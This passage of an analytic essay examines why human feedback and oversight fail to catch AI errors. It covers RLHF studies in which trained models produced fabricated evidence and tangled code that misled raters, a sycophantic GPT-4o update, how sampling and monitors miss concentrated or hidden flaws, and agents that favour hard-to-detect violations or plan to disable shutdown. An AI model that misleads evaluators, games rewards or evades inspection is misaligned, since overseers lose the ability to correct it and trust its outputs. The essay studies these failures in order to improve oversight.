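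The theorem assumes an unusually good rater, who knows their own values and whose choices contain only simple random noise. Real raters could easily do worse. The problem would disappear if a rater knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, since they could then infer the right average return without watching anything, but this is unrealistic. The problem arises when raters judge a policy by what they observe without knowing how the policy produced those observations.

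### Correcting for what raters believe

If raters give wrong feedback because they hold false beliefs, developers might be able to model those beliefs and correct for them. Lang and Forré apply this idea to the robotic hand. If developers know the rater thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the positive feedback as evidence that grasping is good, not as approval of what the hand actually did.

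The same correction would change the result for the fabricated source. Raters preferred the answer with probability 0.7 if they missed the fabrication and 0.05 if they noticed it. The first figure is evidence that people like answers with sources. If everyone shares the same values, the reward for a known fabrication should be ln(0.05 / 0.95), or about −2.9, instead of +0.28. But developers can calculate this only if they know which raters noticed the fabrication.

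Lang and colleagues had already tried a version of this in their 2024 paper, using four small simulated settings in which ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A method given the rater's exact beliefs found it in three of them, although they attributed one of these successes to luck. The method can fail because different values may lead to identical feedback. In the installation example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. The feedback therefore determines only the average value of the two cases, and a reward that strongly favors hiding errors can still fit every vote.

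Specifying a probability for every possible sequence of events is also hopeless for a realistic task. In their 2025 paper, Lang and Forré instead assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is simple or contains a security vulnerability. The true value of an output and the score that the evaluator gives it are both weighted sums:

true value = Σ (actual strength of feature) × (how much the person values it)

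score given = Σ (strength the person believes it has) × (how much the person values it)

Suppose an evaluator values working code at 2 and a vulnerability at −5. The evaluator misses a vulnerability in a working program and scores the program 2. From this score alone, developers can't tell how the evaluator feels about vulnerabilities, and a reward that favors vulnerabilities would fit the feedback equally well. If the evaluator spots a vulnerability in another working program and scores that program −3, developers can infer the −5 from the difference and correct the first program's score.

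To use this remedy, developers must know which features matter, how strongly each one is present in every output, and what the evaluator believed about each output they judged. They must also assume that values add up in this simple way. Knowing the actual features is especially hard, because somebody or something has to find the vulnerability that the evaluator missed. If evaluators never notice a vulnerability in any program, their scores contain no information about how bad they think vulnerabilities are.

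Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement to know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. A richer model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one can, and if the feedback then leaves only one possible answer. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI system. They draw on research on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that people can often interpret. The proposal is preliminary, and they present no experiment showing that it works.

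### Experiments with human raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing people without making it better at the task. They used two tasks whose answers they could check. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem, and an average of 34 tests determined whether the program was correct.

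For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. For programming, they didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that raters typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

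The researchers then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge the reading answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The reading raters had the passage and three minutes per question. The programming raters had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

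| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' accuracy, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

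The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely improved. With the Chatbot Arena reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to the figures that *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reproduces. In one setting, raters performed worse than chance after RLHF.

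Raters judging programs put in slightly more effort after RLHF, spending 558 seconds on the outputs compared with 540 before, and writing slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, it became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the faulty reward was responsible, not reinforcement learning in general.

The trained models' arguments are explanations written for a reader, so how they changed matters for informed oversight. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. Incorrect programs became more tangled and harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs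 often passed. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full test set, compared with 58% for the program written before RLHF.

Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed that claim in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* after examining the code. They found that the training software had cut each passage to 482 tokens. When GPT-4o compared the shortened passages with the originals, it classified about 86–88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. The reward models did not receive the passages at all. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not check its answers, so training could reward only convincing arguments. In their rerun of the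 original setup, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the reading experiment with a newer model that could read the whole passage and reason before answering. They also gave the passage to the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw accuracy fall as the reward rose. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the shortened passages may not explain all of the original result.

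They repeated only one of the three settings and did not rerun the study with human raters. In the programming setting, they found that the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which might have encouraged dense code. They would still be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming effect.

The original authors replied in another version of the article, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that cutting off long inputs is common outside the best-funded laboratories, and said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. This is a reasonable thing to study, but the original paper did not mention it, and it changes what the experiment shows. The reading results are good evidence that training produces persuasive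 errors when the grader can't check the facts, but weak evidence that it does so when the grader can.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different setting. After RLHF, the share of responses that received an evaluator's top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common on a test set about marketplace products: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). The increases were smaller on questions about politics, ranging from about 4% for paltering and unverified claims to about 10% for weasel words.

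### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a user told the model that they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model answered that this was "incredibly powerful".

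OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The company trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable answers, and that the model's memory of earlier conversations can make sycophancy worse.

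OpenAI relied partly on approval both to train the model and to check it before release, so this check could not reveal the error that approval had caused in training. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

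OpenAI's account is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes. Users were also rating their own conversations, which Chandna and colleagues consider importantly different from paid raters following instructions. A user who wants encouragement may give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer without believing anything false about it. Their approval then doesn't match their long-term interests, and showing them more of what the system did would not necessarily help. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes a similar, earlier explanation from OpenAI, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

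OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block future releases over concerns about a model's behavior, even when user tests looked good. This gives more weight to people looking for problems than to people reporting what they like.

Sycophancy also makes it harder to check a model's answers by questioning it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed models' answers in 4–11% of cases, although the question contains no new information. When a model backs down, an overseer can't easily tell whether it found a mistake or gave in. The paper suggests that RLHF taught the models to treat such questions as a sign of disapproval, but it did not examine their internals. Casper and colleagues noted in 2023 that models also show sycophancy before RLHF, and it was unclear how much RLHF adds. *How RLHF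 Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) addresses this by setting out conditions under which a bias in people's preferences carries over into the reward and then into the model's behavior.

### Which limits could better raters overcome?

Casper and colleagues call a problem with RLHF tractable if developers could reasonably address it by doing RLHF better, and fundamental if addressing it would require a different method. They say the distinction is not strict.

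Many ordinary errors are tractable. Raters get tired or distracted, and those paid a fixed amount per example have a reason to hurry, so better pay and more time would help. Casper and colleagues also count partial observability as tractable, since developers can often show raters more. A second camera would have exposed the robotic hand, and a log that always records errors would have removed the incentive to hide them. In the fabricated-source example, an interface that automatically looked up each citation might easily raise the share of raters who notice the fabrication from 20% to well over 31%, which would reverse the sign of the reward.

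Casper and colleagues classify two other problems as fundamental. The first is that people can't evaluate difficult work well, even with complete information and plenty of time. As evidence, they cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which raters with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by an AI model. The second is that people can be misled, and RLHF rewards a model when it succeeds in misleading them. More time and better pay would reduce both problems, but a sufficiently capable system could still produce errors that its raters cannot find. Casper and colleagues add that budgets are always limited, so developers must trade the quality of feedback against its cost.

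The theory of partial observability suggests that this category is less tractable than it sounds. Showing raters everything in a short log is easy, but showing them everything an agent saw is much harder when it has read hundreds of web pages. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who has the information but no time to use it is in much the same position as one who never had it. Wen and colleagues gave raters in the reading task the full passage, but few people can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes.

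The main argument for RLHF is that people can often judge an output more easily than they can produce it, as with the simulated robot's backflip. RLHF can also improve accuracy. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, a reward model trained on ordinary website users' preferences, without an answer key, helped raise accuracy by 23 points once it could see the passage.

This defense is strongest when a bad output has visible faults, or when a good one is easy to confirm. It is weaker for work like the copied painting, where the evidence of a fault lies in how the agent made it. How hard an output is to judge also depends on what training has selected for. In Wen and colleagues' study, programmers correctly judged 69% of the model's programs before RLHF and 54% afterwards, on the same kind of problem and with the same amount of time. Even if part of that drop came from faults in the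 setup, a developer who measures how well raters judge an early model cannot assume that they will judge the trained one equally well.

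## What inspecting every output would take

The raters in Wen and colleagues' study judged outputs one at a time, with several minutes for each. A popular AI system produces far more outputs than people could judge this way. Calls for human oversight of such a system can mean that a person sees every output, understands every output, or judges every output before it takes effect.

Meeting one of these demands doesn't guarantee the others. A manager who scrolls through the program for the customer database has seen it but may not have understood it. A programmer who works out what it does with two customers of the same name has understood the part that matters, but if she does so the day after the program ran, a customer's record may already be gone. A clerk who has to click "approve" before any program runs acts in time but may not understand what the program does.

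Training depends mainly on understanding. Nobody has to see every output, because the reward model stands in for the raters, but it also copies their mistakes. Timing matters less. A bad answer to a practice prompt usually affects nobody, and a low reward can still change the system's later behavior. (An agent that acts on real computers during training is an exception.)

In deployment, the requirements depend on the possible harm. If developers can undo errors, they may only need to understand a sample of outputs afterward. If a single output could do irreversible harm, somebody has to judge every output of that kind before it is used, and understand it well enough to judge correctly.

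### The labor of reading everything

ChatGPT users send billions of messages a day. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news report from 2025, gives the company's figure of more than 3 billion, while Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a commercial guide, treats 2.5 billion as the latest official figure. Both probably understate current use, since CTV News reports that OpenAI's products have passed 1 billion active users, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes people using ChatGPT more often over time.

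Suppose each message gets one reply of 200 words, and a person reads 240 words a minute. These are assumptions, but changing them moderately would not affect the conclusion. Each reply takes 50 seconds to read, and a day's replies take

3 billion × 200 ÷ 240 = 2.5 billion minutes, or about 41.7 million hours

If each reader works eight hours without a break, this requires 5.2 million people on duty every day, or about 7.3 million employees working five days a week. The lower figure of 2.5 billion messages would still require about 6.1 million employees. At $15 an hour, reading 3 billion replies a day would cost about $228 billion a year. Reporter.gr put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at $13 billion at the time.

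All this labor would only ensure that someone had seen each reply. Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes per question on a reading task. At that rate, judging every ChatGPT reply would require almost 19 million people on duty. OpenAI would also have to hold back each reply until someone had judged it, if the check were to happen before the reply took effect.

Images are much quicker to look at. Digital Trends reports OpenAI's estimate that people generate about 4 billion images a week with its tools. At five seconds each, about 100,000 people on duty could look at them all, but they could not tell from a glance that an image is plagiarized.

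### What a sample can catch

Since nobody can read everything, developers can inspect a random sample. Let p be the share of outputs that are bad, d the chance that an inspector recognizes a bad one, and n the number of outputs inspected. Each inspection finds a bad output with probability pd, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − pd)^n

If one output in 100,000 is bad and inspectors recognize every bad output they see, inspecting 10,000 outputs gives a 9.5% chance of finding a bad one. The table shows how this chance changes with the sample size and the inspectors' skill.

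| Outputs inspected | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 39% | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | >99.9% | 99.3% | 63% |

Inspecting a sample of 300,000 outputs is feasible, since at three minutes each it takes 1,875 people one working day. But a system that produces 3 billion outputs a day with this error rate produces 30,000 bad ones, and the sample will contain about three of them. The inspectors will very probably learn that the problem exists, but nearly all the bad outputs will still reach users.

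The formula also assumes that d is the same for every bad output. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which discusses AI agents that do AI safety research, gives two reasons to doubt this. It argues that optimization concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that outputs from AI systems with the same weights and training data may have more closely related errors than the work of different people.

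To see the effect of optimization, suppose half of the bad outputs have an obvious flaw, which inspectors recognize 90% of the time, and half have a hidden flaw, which they recognize 0.1% of the time. Inspectors need a sample of about 665,000 outputs for a 95% chance of recognizing at least one bad one. Developers then train the system on what the inspectors found, and the obvious flaws disappear. Half of the bad outputs remain, but inspectors now need a sample of about 600 million. In a sample of the same size, they report about 900 times fewer problems, so the system seems to have improved much more than it has.

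Inspecting more outputs helps less when inspectors' errors are correlated across outputs. Suppose there is a 50% chance that inspectors can recognize a certain flaw at all. The average value of d is then 0.5, but their chance of finding the flaw is never more than 50%, however many outputs they inspect. If they instead had an independent 50% chance of recognizing each instance, a million inspections would almost certainly be enough to find the flaw.

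### When errors can wait

Whether developers can accept missing nearly all bad outputs depends on what those outputs do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines an argument that a developer could use to justify deploying a system, but only in "low-stakes" contexts, where it would take many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome. In these contexts, developers can find errors in a sample of outputs and correct them with further training while the system is in use.

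Suppose each of the 30,000 daily errors costs somebody a dollar, and developers take a week to find and fix the cause. The total cost is $210,000, which a large company can easily afford. The total stays this low only if the developers recognize the errors and further training removes them. Small errors that nobody recognizes can continue for years and add up to serious harm, even if no single output is dangerous.

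Sampling works badly when one output can do irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of a hospital's records. If inspectors with perfect judgment examine 300,000 outputs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about one in 100,000. If the system produces 3 billion outputs a day, that still allows up to 30,000 errors a day. To be equally confident that there is less than one error a day on average, they would have to inspect about 9 billion outputs, or three days' worth.

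Even that would describe only the outputs they had sampled. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* acknowledges that its argument does not hold in high-stakes settings, partly because developers can no longer rely on continued training to keep the error rate steady. The system may meet unfamiliar situations, or it may have behaved well during training only to avoid being changed. One possible remedy is to apply similar methods to candidate actions before the system takes any of them.

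Inspecting every dangerous action would be practical if such actions were rare and easy to identify. For example, a company could require approval for every command that permanently deletes data and inspect only a sample of ordinary replies. But someone has to decide which actions need approval, and a dangerous action misclassified as harmless would skip it.

The same paper suggests that early, highly capable systems could do safety research under careful conditions, where the stakes might be low. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* makes this less reassuring. It warns that research errors could stay hidden, and that even correct findings could be combined into an overconfident assessment of safety. Although a single mistaken report may do little harm, developers could do a great deal of harm if they relied on a hundred such reports and deployed a dangerous system.

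### Improbable oversight

Saunders's "improbable oversight" is a method of deterring cheating that inspectors rarely catch. It makes the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must be more severe the less certain it is.

Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1 when it goes undetected, and inspectors detect it once in a thousand times. When they do, the system gets a penalty L instead of the reward. Its expected reward from cheating is

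0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × L

If L is greater than 999, this is negative, and a system that maximizes expected reward would do honest work for no reward rather than cheat.

Saunders applies this to an agent that writes critical essays using a library too large for its overseer to search. The overseer picks some books at random and checks whether the agent copied from them. The check will usually miss the source of a copied essay, but it always has some chance of finding it. A random search can therefore replace an exhaustive one, provided the overseer recognizes copying when it has the source.

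Improbable oversight does nothing about flaws that inspectors cannot recognize, because no penalty is large enough if the chance of detection is zero. Rare penalties are also hard to learn from. Saunders assumes that the agent understands how its reward works, but reinforcement learning normally teaches a system through the rewards it actually receives. If the system cheats 500 times during training, there is a 61% chance that it never receives the penalty and training only reinforces the cheating.

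False alarms can also remove the incentive to work honestly. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest system once in a thousand times, honest work with a reward of 1 has an expected reward of 0.999 − 0.999 = 0, the same as cheating. The chance of a false accusation has to be much smaller than the already small chance of catching a real cheat. Saunders recognized a version of this danger in a more general scheme, where the overseer receives random strings as advice about how the agent might be cheating. Some of these strings might persuade the overseer that safe actions are forbidden.

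He also found that a large penalty distorts the choices of an agent that is unsure whether it is breaking the rules. Suppose the agent can write about Shakespeare or an obscure blog post, and estimates that either essay has a 1% chance of accidentally repeating published work. If the essay does repeat something, a random check has a one in ten chance of exposing it if it is about Shakespeare, since so many books discuss him, and a one in a thousand chance if it is about the blog post. With a penalty of 999, the expected penalty is about 1 for the Shakespeare essay and 0.01 for the blog post essay. The agent will write about the blog post, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be much more valuable.

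The agent has therefore learned to prefer work where violations are hard to detect. Saunders proposed adjusting the penalty for each action to the chance of detection, so that the expected penalty depends only on how likely the action is to break the rules. He considered it unrealistic to know the chance of detection exactly. A low estimate would still deter violations that the agent knows about, but would only partly remove its preference for work where violations are hard to detect.

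Saunders suggested another use of the idea, in which the overseer stops an agent at a random moment, examines its memory, and punishes it for planning to disable its shutdown button or for hiding information. The agent has to start out safe and transparent, and the overseer has to understand its memory well enough to detect any attempt to become unsafe or opaque. If the agent disables the button anyway, a penalty cannot undo the harm.

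### People as inspectors

Software companies already have a system for judging work before it takes effect. A programmer submits a pull request, a proposed set of code changes, and a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened to this system at a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling completed pull requests per engineer using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

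By the end, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
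| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Almost all of the decline in human review was in reviews with comments. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Neither count measures understanding directly, because a reviewer can read carefully without commenting or leave a trivial comment. But the number of changes reviewers visibly engaged with did not keep up with the number submitted.

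Reading all the code may have been feasible. In April 2026, an active developer submitted about 44 pull requests, and the median one changed 61 lines. If a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, 44 changes of this size take about nine hours a month. This is a low estimate because some changes are much larger, and understanding a change can mean reading the code around it. But it is a tiny amount of work compared with reading every ChatGPT reply, and the company still let human review decline.

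The consequences for quality are unclear. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They also found no sign that reviewers neglected AI-authored code in particular. AI-authored changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments. The problem was the total volume of work. These findings come from a single company with unusually generous AI budgets.

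Open-source projects show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects at 224 organizations and counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it. The review rate stayed at about 80% for pull requests with no detectable AI use and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for much of it. Among a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

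In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most survey respondents reported having more pull requests to review and receiving low-effort AI-authored submissions from newcomers. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said the extra work can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. They found AI reviewers useful but worried about relying on them too much, and those who used them did not report less difficulty keeping up. These self-reports can identify a problem but cannot measure how many errors reviewers miss.

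Reviewers with enough time to inspect every output can still misjudge what they see. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) compared 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people use such systems. He concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and examine its output less carefully. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Training and explicit instructions to check the system reduce this bias but do not remove it.

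People also make mistakes when they disagree with an algorithm. American judges often overrule recommendations to release defendants before trial, and several studies have found that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green mentions one exception, a child welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Most of his evidence concerns risk scores and similar predictions, so it doesn't give an error rate for people reviewing a chatbot's answers or an agent's code. But the difficulty is the same, since institutions often adopt a system because it outperforms people and then ask people to catch its mistakes.

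Some policies try to solve this by requiring the overseer to understand the system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly. Informed oversight requires more, because an employee might know that a loan system is less reliable for people with short credit histories and still not know why it rejected a particular applicant.

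Explanations may not fill this gap. Green cites studies in which they increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and one in which they increased trust despite having no basis in how the algorithm worked. Having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion is more promising, and has improved results in some experiments. Green proposes that before government agencies rely on a form of oversight, they produce evidence that it works and submit that evidence to public review. If the evidence shows that people cannot catch the algorithm's errors, the agency should not justify adopting the algorithm on the grounds that people approve its outputs.

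## What makes an explanation faithful rather than plausible

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the output. The baseless explanations that won people's trust in one of the studies Green cites were plausible but not faithful. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) often conflated the two properties, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that this was dangerous. They gave the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case, since the judge will act on it.

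An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. If a program rejected a loan application because it arrived on a Tuesday, an accurate explanation would sound absurd.

Plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that technical terms in a medical explanation may convince a layperson, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is wrong. Faithfulness doesn't change with the reader, because it depends on how the explanation relates to the model. (In research on text generation, "faithful" has an older meaning, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes from this one. A summary is faithful in the older sense if the source text supports it.)

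### Two models with the same reasons

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models that decide which patients need treatment for lead poisoning. Model A uses the patient's symptoms and blood count. Model B uses only the patient's postcode, because most past cases came from a district with old lead pipes, and then cites whatever relevant symptoms it finds in the file as its reasons. The hospital checks both models on a thousand files, and they give the same answers and the same written reasons, such as "abdominal pain, fatigue and anemia together suggest lead poisoning".

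An overseer who reads only this text can learn a good deal about medicine. She can judge whether these symptoms suggest lead poisoning and, if she also has the file, whether the patient has them. But she can't learn which model wrote the text. By Bayes' rule, her odds after reading it are

P(B | text) / P(A | text) = [ P(text | B) / P(text | A) ] × [ P(B) / P(A) ]

Both models produce the text with the same probability, so the first factor on the right is one and her odds don't change. If she thought there was a 10% chance that she was reading model B, she should still think so after a thousand explanations, however good a doctor she is.

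The difference matters to a patient who has the same symptoms but lives across town, because model A would recommend treatment and model B would not. The overseer could discover this by changing the postcode in a file and running the model again. This experiment gives her information that the explanations don't contain. Since symptoms and postcodes can vary independently, the two models must disagree on some possible file, but she has to think of trying it.

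Explanations are more informative when models with different reasons produce different explanations. If model B mentioned the postcode in even a few of its explanations, someone who read a thousand of them would probably discover that it uses the postcode.

### Why people's ratings can't measure faithfulness

Raters would give the two models' explanations the same score, since the words are the same. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so a rating measures plausibility. They also advise against scoring explanations by how closely they match human ones, because researchers also need to explain a model's mistakes, and a person's reasons for the right answer don't show why the model gave a wrong one.

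It also doesn't prove much about an explanation's faithfulness if people make better decisions with it than without it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its outputs with a heat map, which highlights the words that supposedly mattered most. The map highlights random meaningful words when the system's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would reject the answers with highlighted punctuation and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

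People can still help test faithfulness through tasks other than rating explanations. In forward simulation, for example, a person sees the input and the explanation and predicts the model's output. Researchers then compare the prediction with the actual output, so the result doesn't depend on whether the person liked the explanation.

### Three assumptions, and a counterexample to each

Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers had a collection of tests for faithfulness but no shared definition of it. They traced these tests to three assumptions, which they did not necessarily endorse.

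The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It implies that an explanation method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when their predictions are the same. The hospital's models are a counterexample to the assumption, at least on the thousand files. A faithful method would name the symptoms for model A and the postcode for model B, so a test based on this assumption would wrongly reject it but pass a method that named the symptoms for both.

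The prediction assumption, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, can fail when a rule has a sharp cutoff. If a bank approves every applicant who earns at least $30,000, applicants with incomes of $29,999 and $30,000 get opposite decisions from the same rule. With language models, it is also hard to say which inputs are similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can unexpectedly change a model's output, although most readers would consider the two prompts identical.

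The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Researchers who rely on it often delete the words that an explanation marks as important and check whether the prediction changes. "The film was not bad" is a counterexample to independence, because the effect of "bad" depends on "not". Deletion can also fail because the model doesn't need the deleted words. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that language models may still predict a sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expresses one. The explanation could have been wrong about which words mattered, or the model could have used those words when they were present and relied on general knowledge once they were removed.

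### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Assumptions this strong make it easy to find a case in which a method fails. Jacovi and Goldberg expected researchers to keep finding such cases for every method, because an explanation simplifies a process and must lose information that will matter for some inputs. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful.

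They suggested two ways of grading faithfulness. One is by model and task, since an explanation method might work well for judging the sentiment of film reviews but badly for answering questions. The other is by input, so that researchers could trust the explanations of particular decisions, or of a group of similar ones, even when the method fails elsewhere.

They left the exact measure for others to develop, and researchers still haven't agreed on one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about faithfulness, still describes it as an open problem. Researchers can't observe the decision process directly, so they use different proxies for it, and these can lead to different conclusions about the same explanation.

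The case for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree is persuasive, but a single grade can mislead an overseer. A method could explain 99% of a hospital model's decisions faithfully, while the other 1% are the patients the model turned away because of where they live. Grading different kinds of input separately would solve this problem if researchers knew which inputs to separate.

### Is attention an explanation?

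Shortly before Jacovi and Goldberg's paper, two groups argued about whether attention explains a network's predictions. An attention mechanism computes a weight for each position in the input, with all the weights adding up to one, and uses these weights to combine the information from all positions. The weights are easy to display as a heat map, and many researchers treated the highlighted words as the reason for the prediction.

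Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on recurrent networks, an older type of language network. One example is a hostile film review containing the words "what a waste of time". The trained network gave a high attention weight to "waste", which looks like a good reason for classifying the review as negative. Jain and Wallace then replaced the attention weights with others that emphasized "was", without changing the rest of the network. The output was 0.01 in both cases, which means strongly negative. They argued that "waste" and "was" couldn't both be responsible, so highlighting either one was misleading.

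Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each review, whereas in a real network the component that produces them is trained together with everything else. They therefore trained new networks to copy the original's predictions with different attention weights. This worked on some tasks, although the weights usually differed less from the original's than in Jain and Wallace's experiment.

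They also checked whether the new weights contained useful information about the words by giving them to a simpler model that read each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the new weights. The original network had apparently learned something real about which words matter. On one set of medical records, however, the new weights worked just as well as the original.

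Much of the disagreement came from what each side wanted an explanation to be. Jain and Wallace wanted the explanation that identified what was responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that whether this is enough depends on if one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. One of several accounts that fit the output is enough for a user who only wants a sensible account of why a review is negative, but not for an overseer who wants to know whether a model used a patient's postcode.

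### Explanations learned from people

Attention weights are at least part of the model's computation, whereas a written explanation is another output, which a model can learn to produce by imitating people.

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, collected human explanations for a large set of sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". Annotators saw the correct label and explained it, in this case by writing that holding a stick implies using one's hands. Their explanations justify the label but contain no information about how any model reaches it, so a model trained to imitate them learns to give the reasons a person would give.

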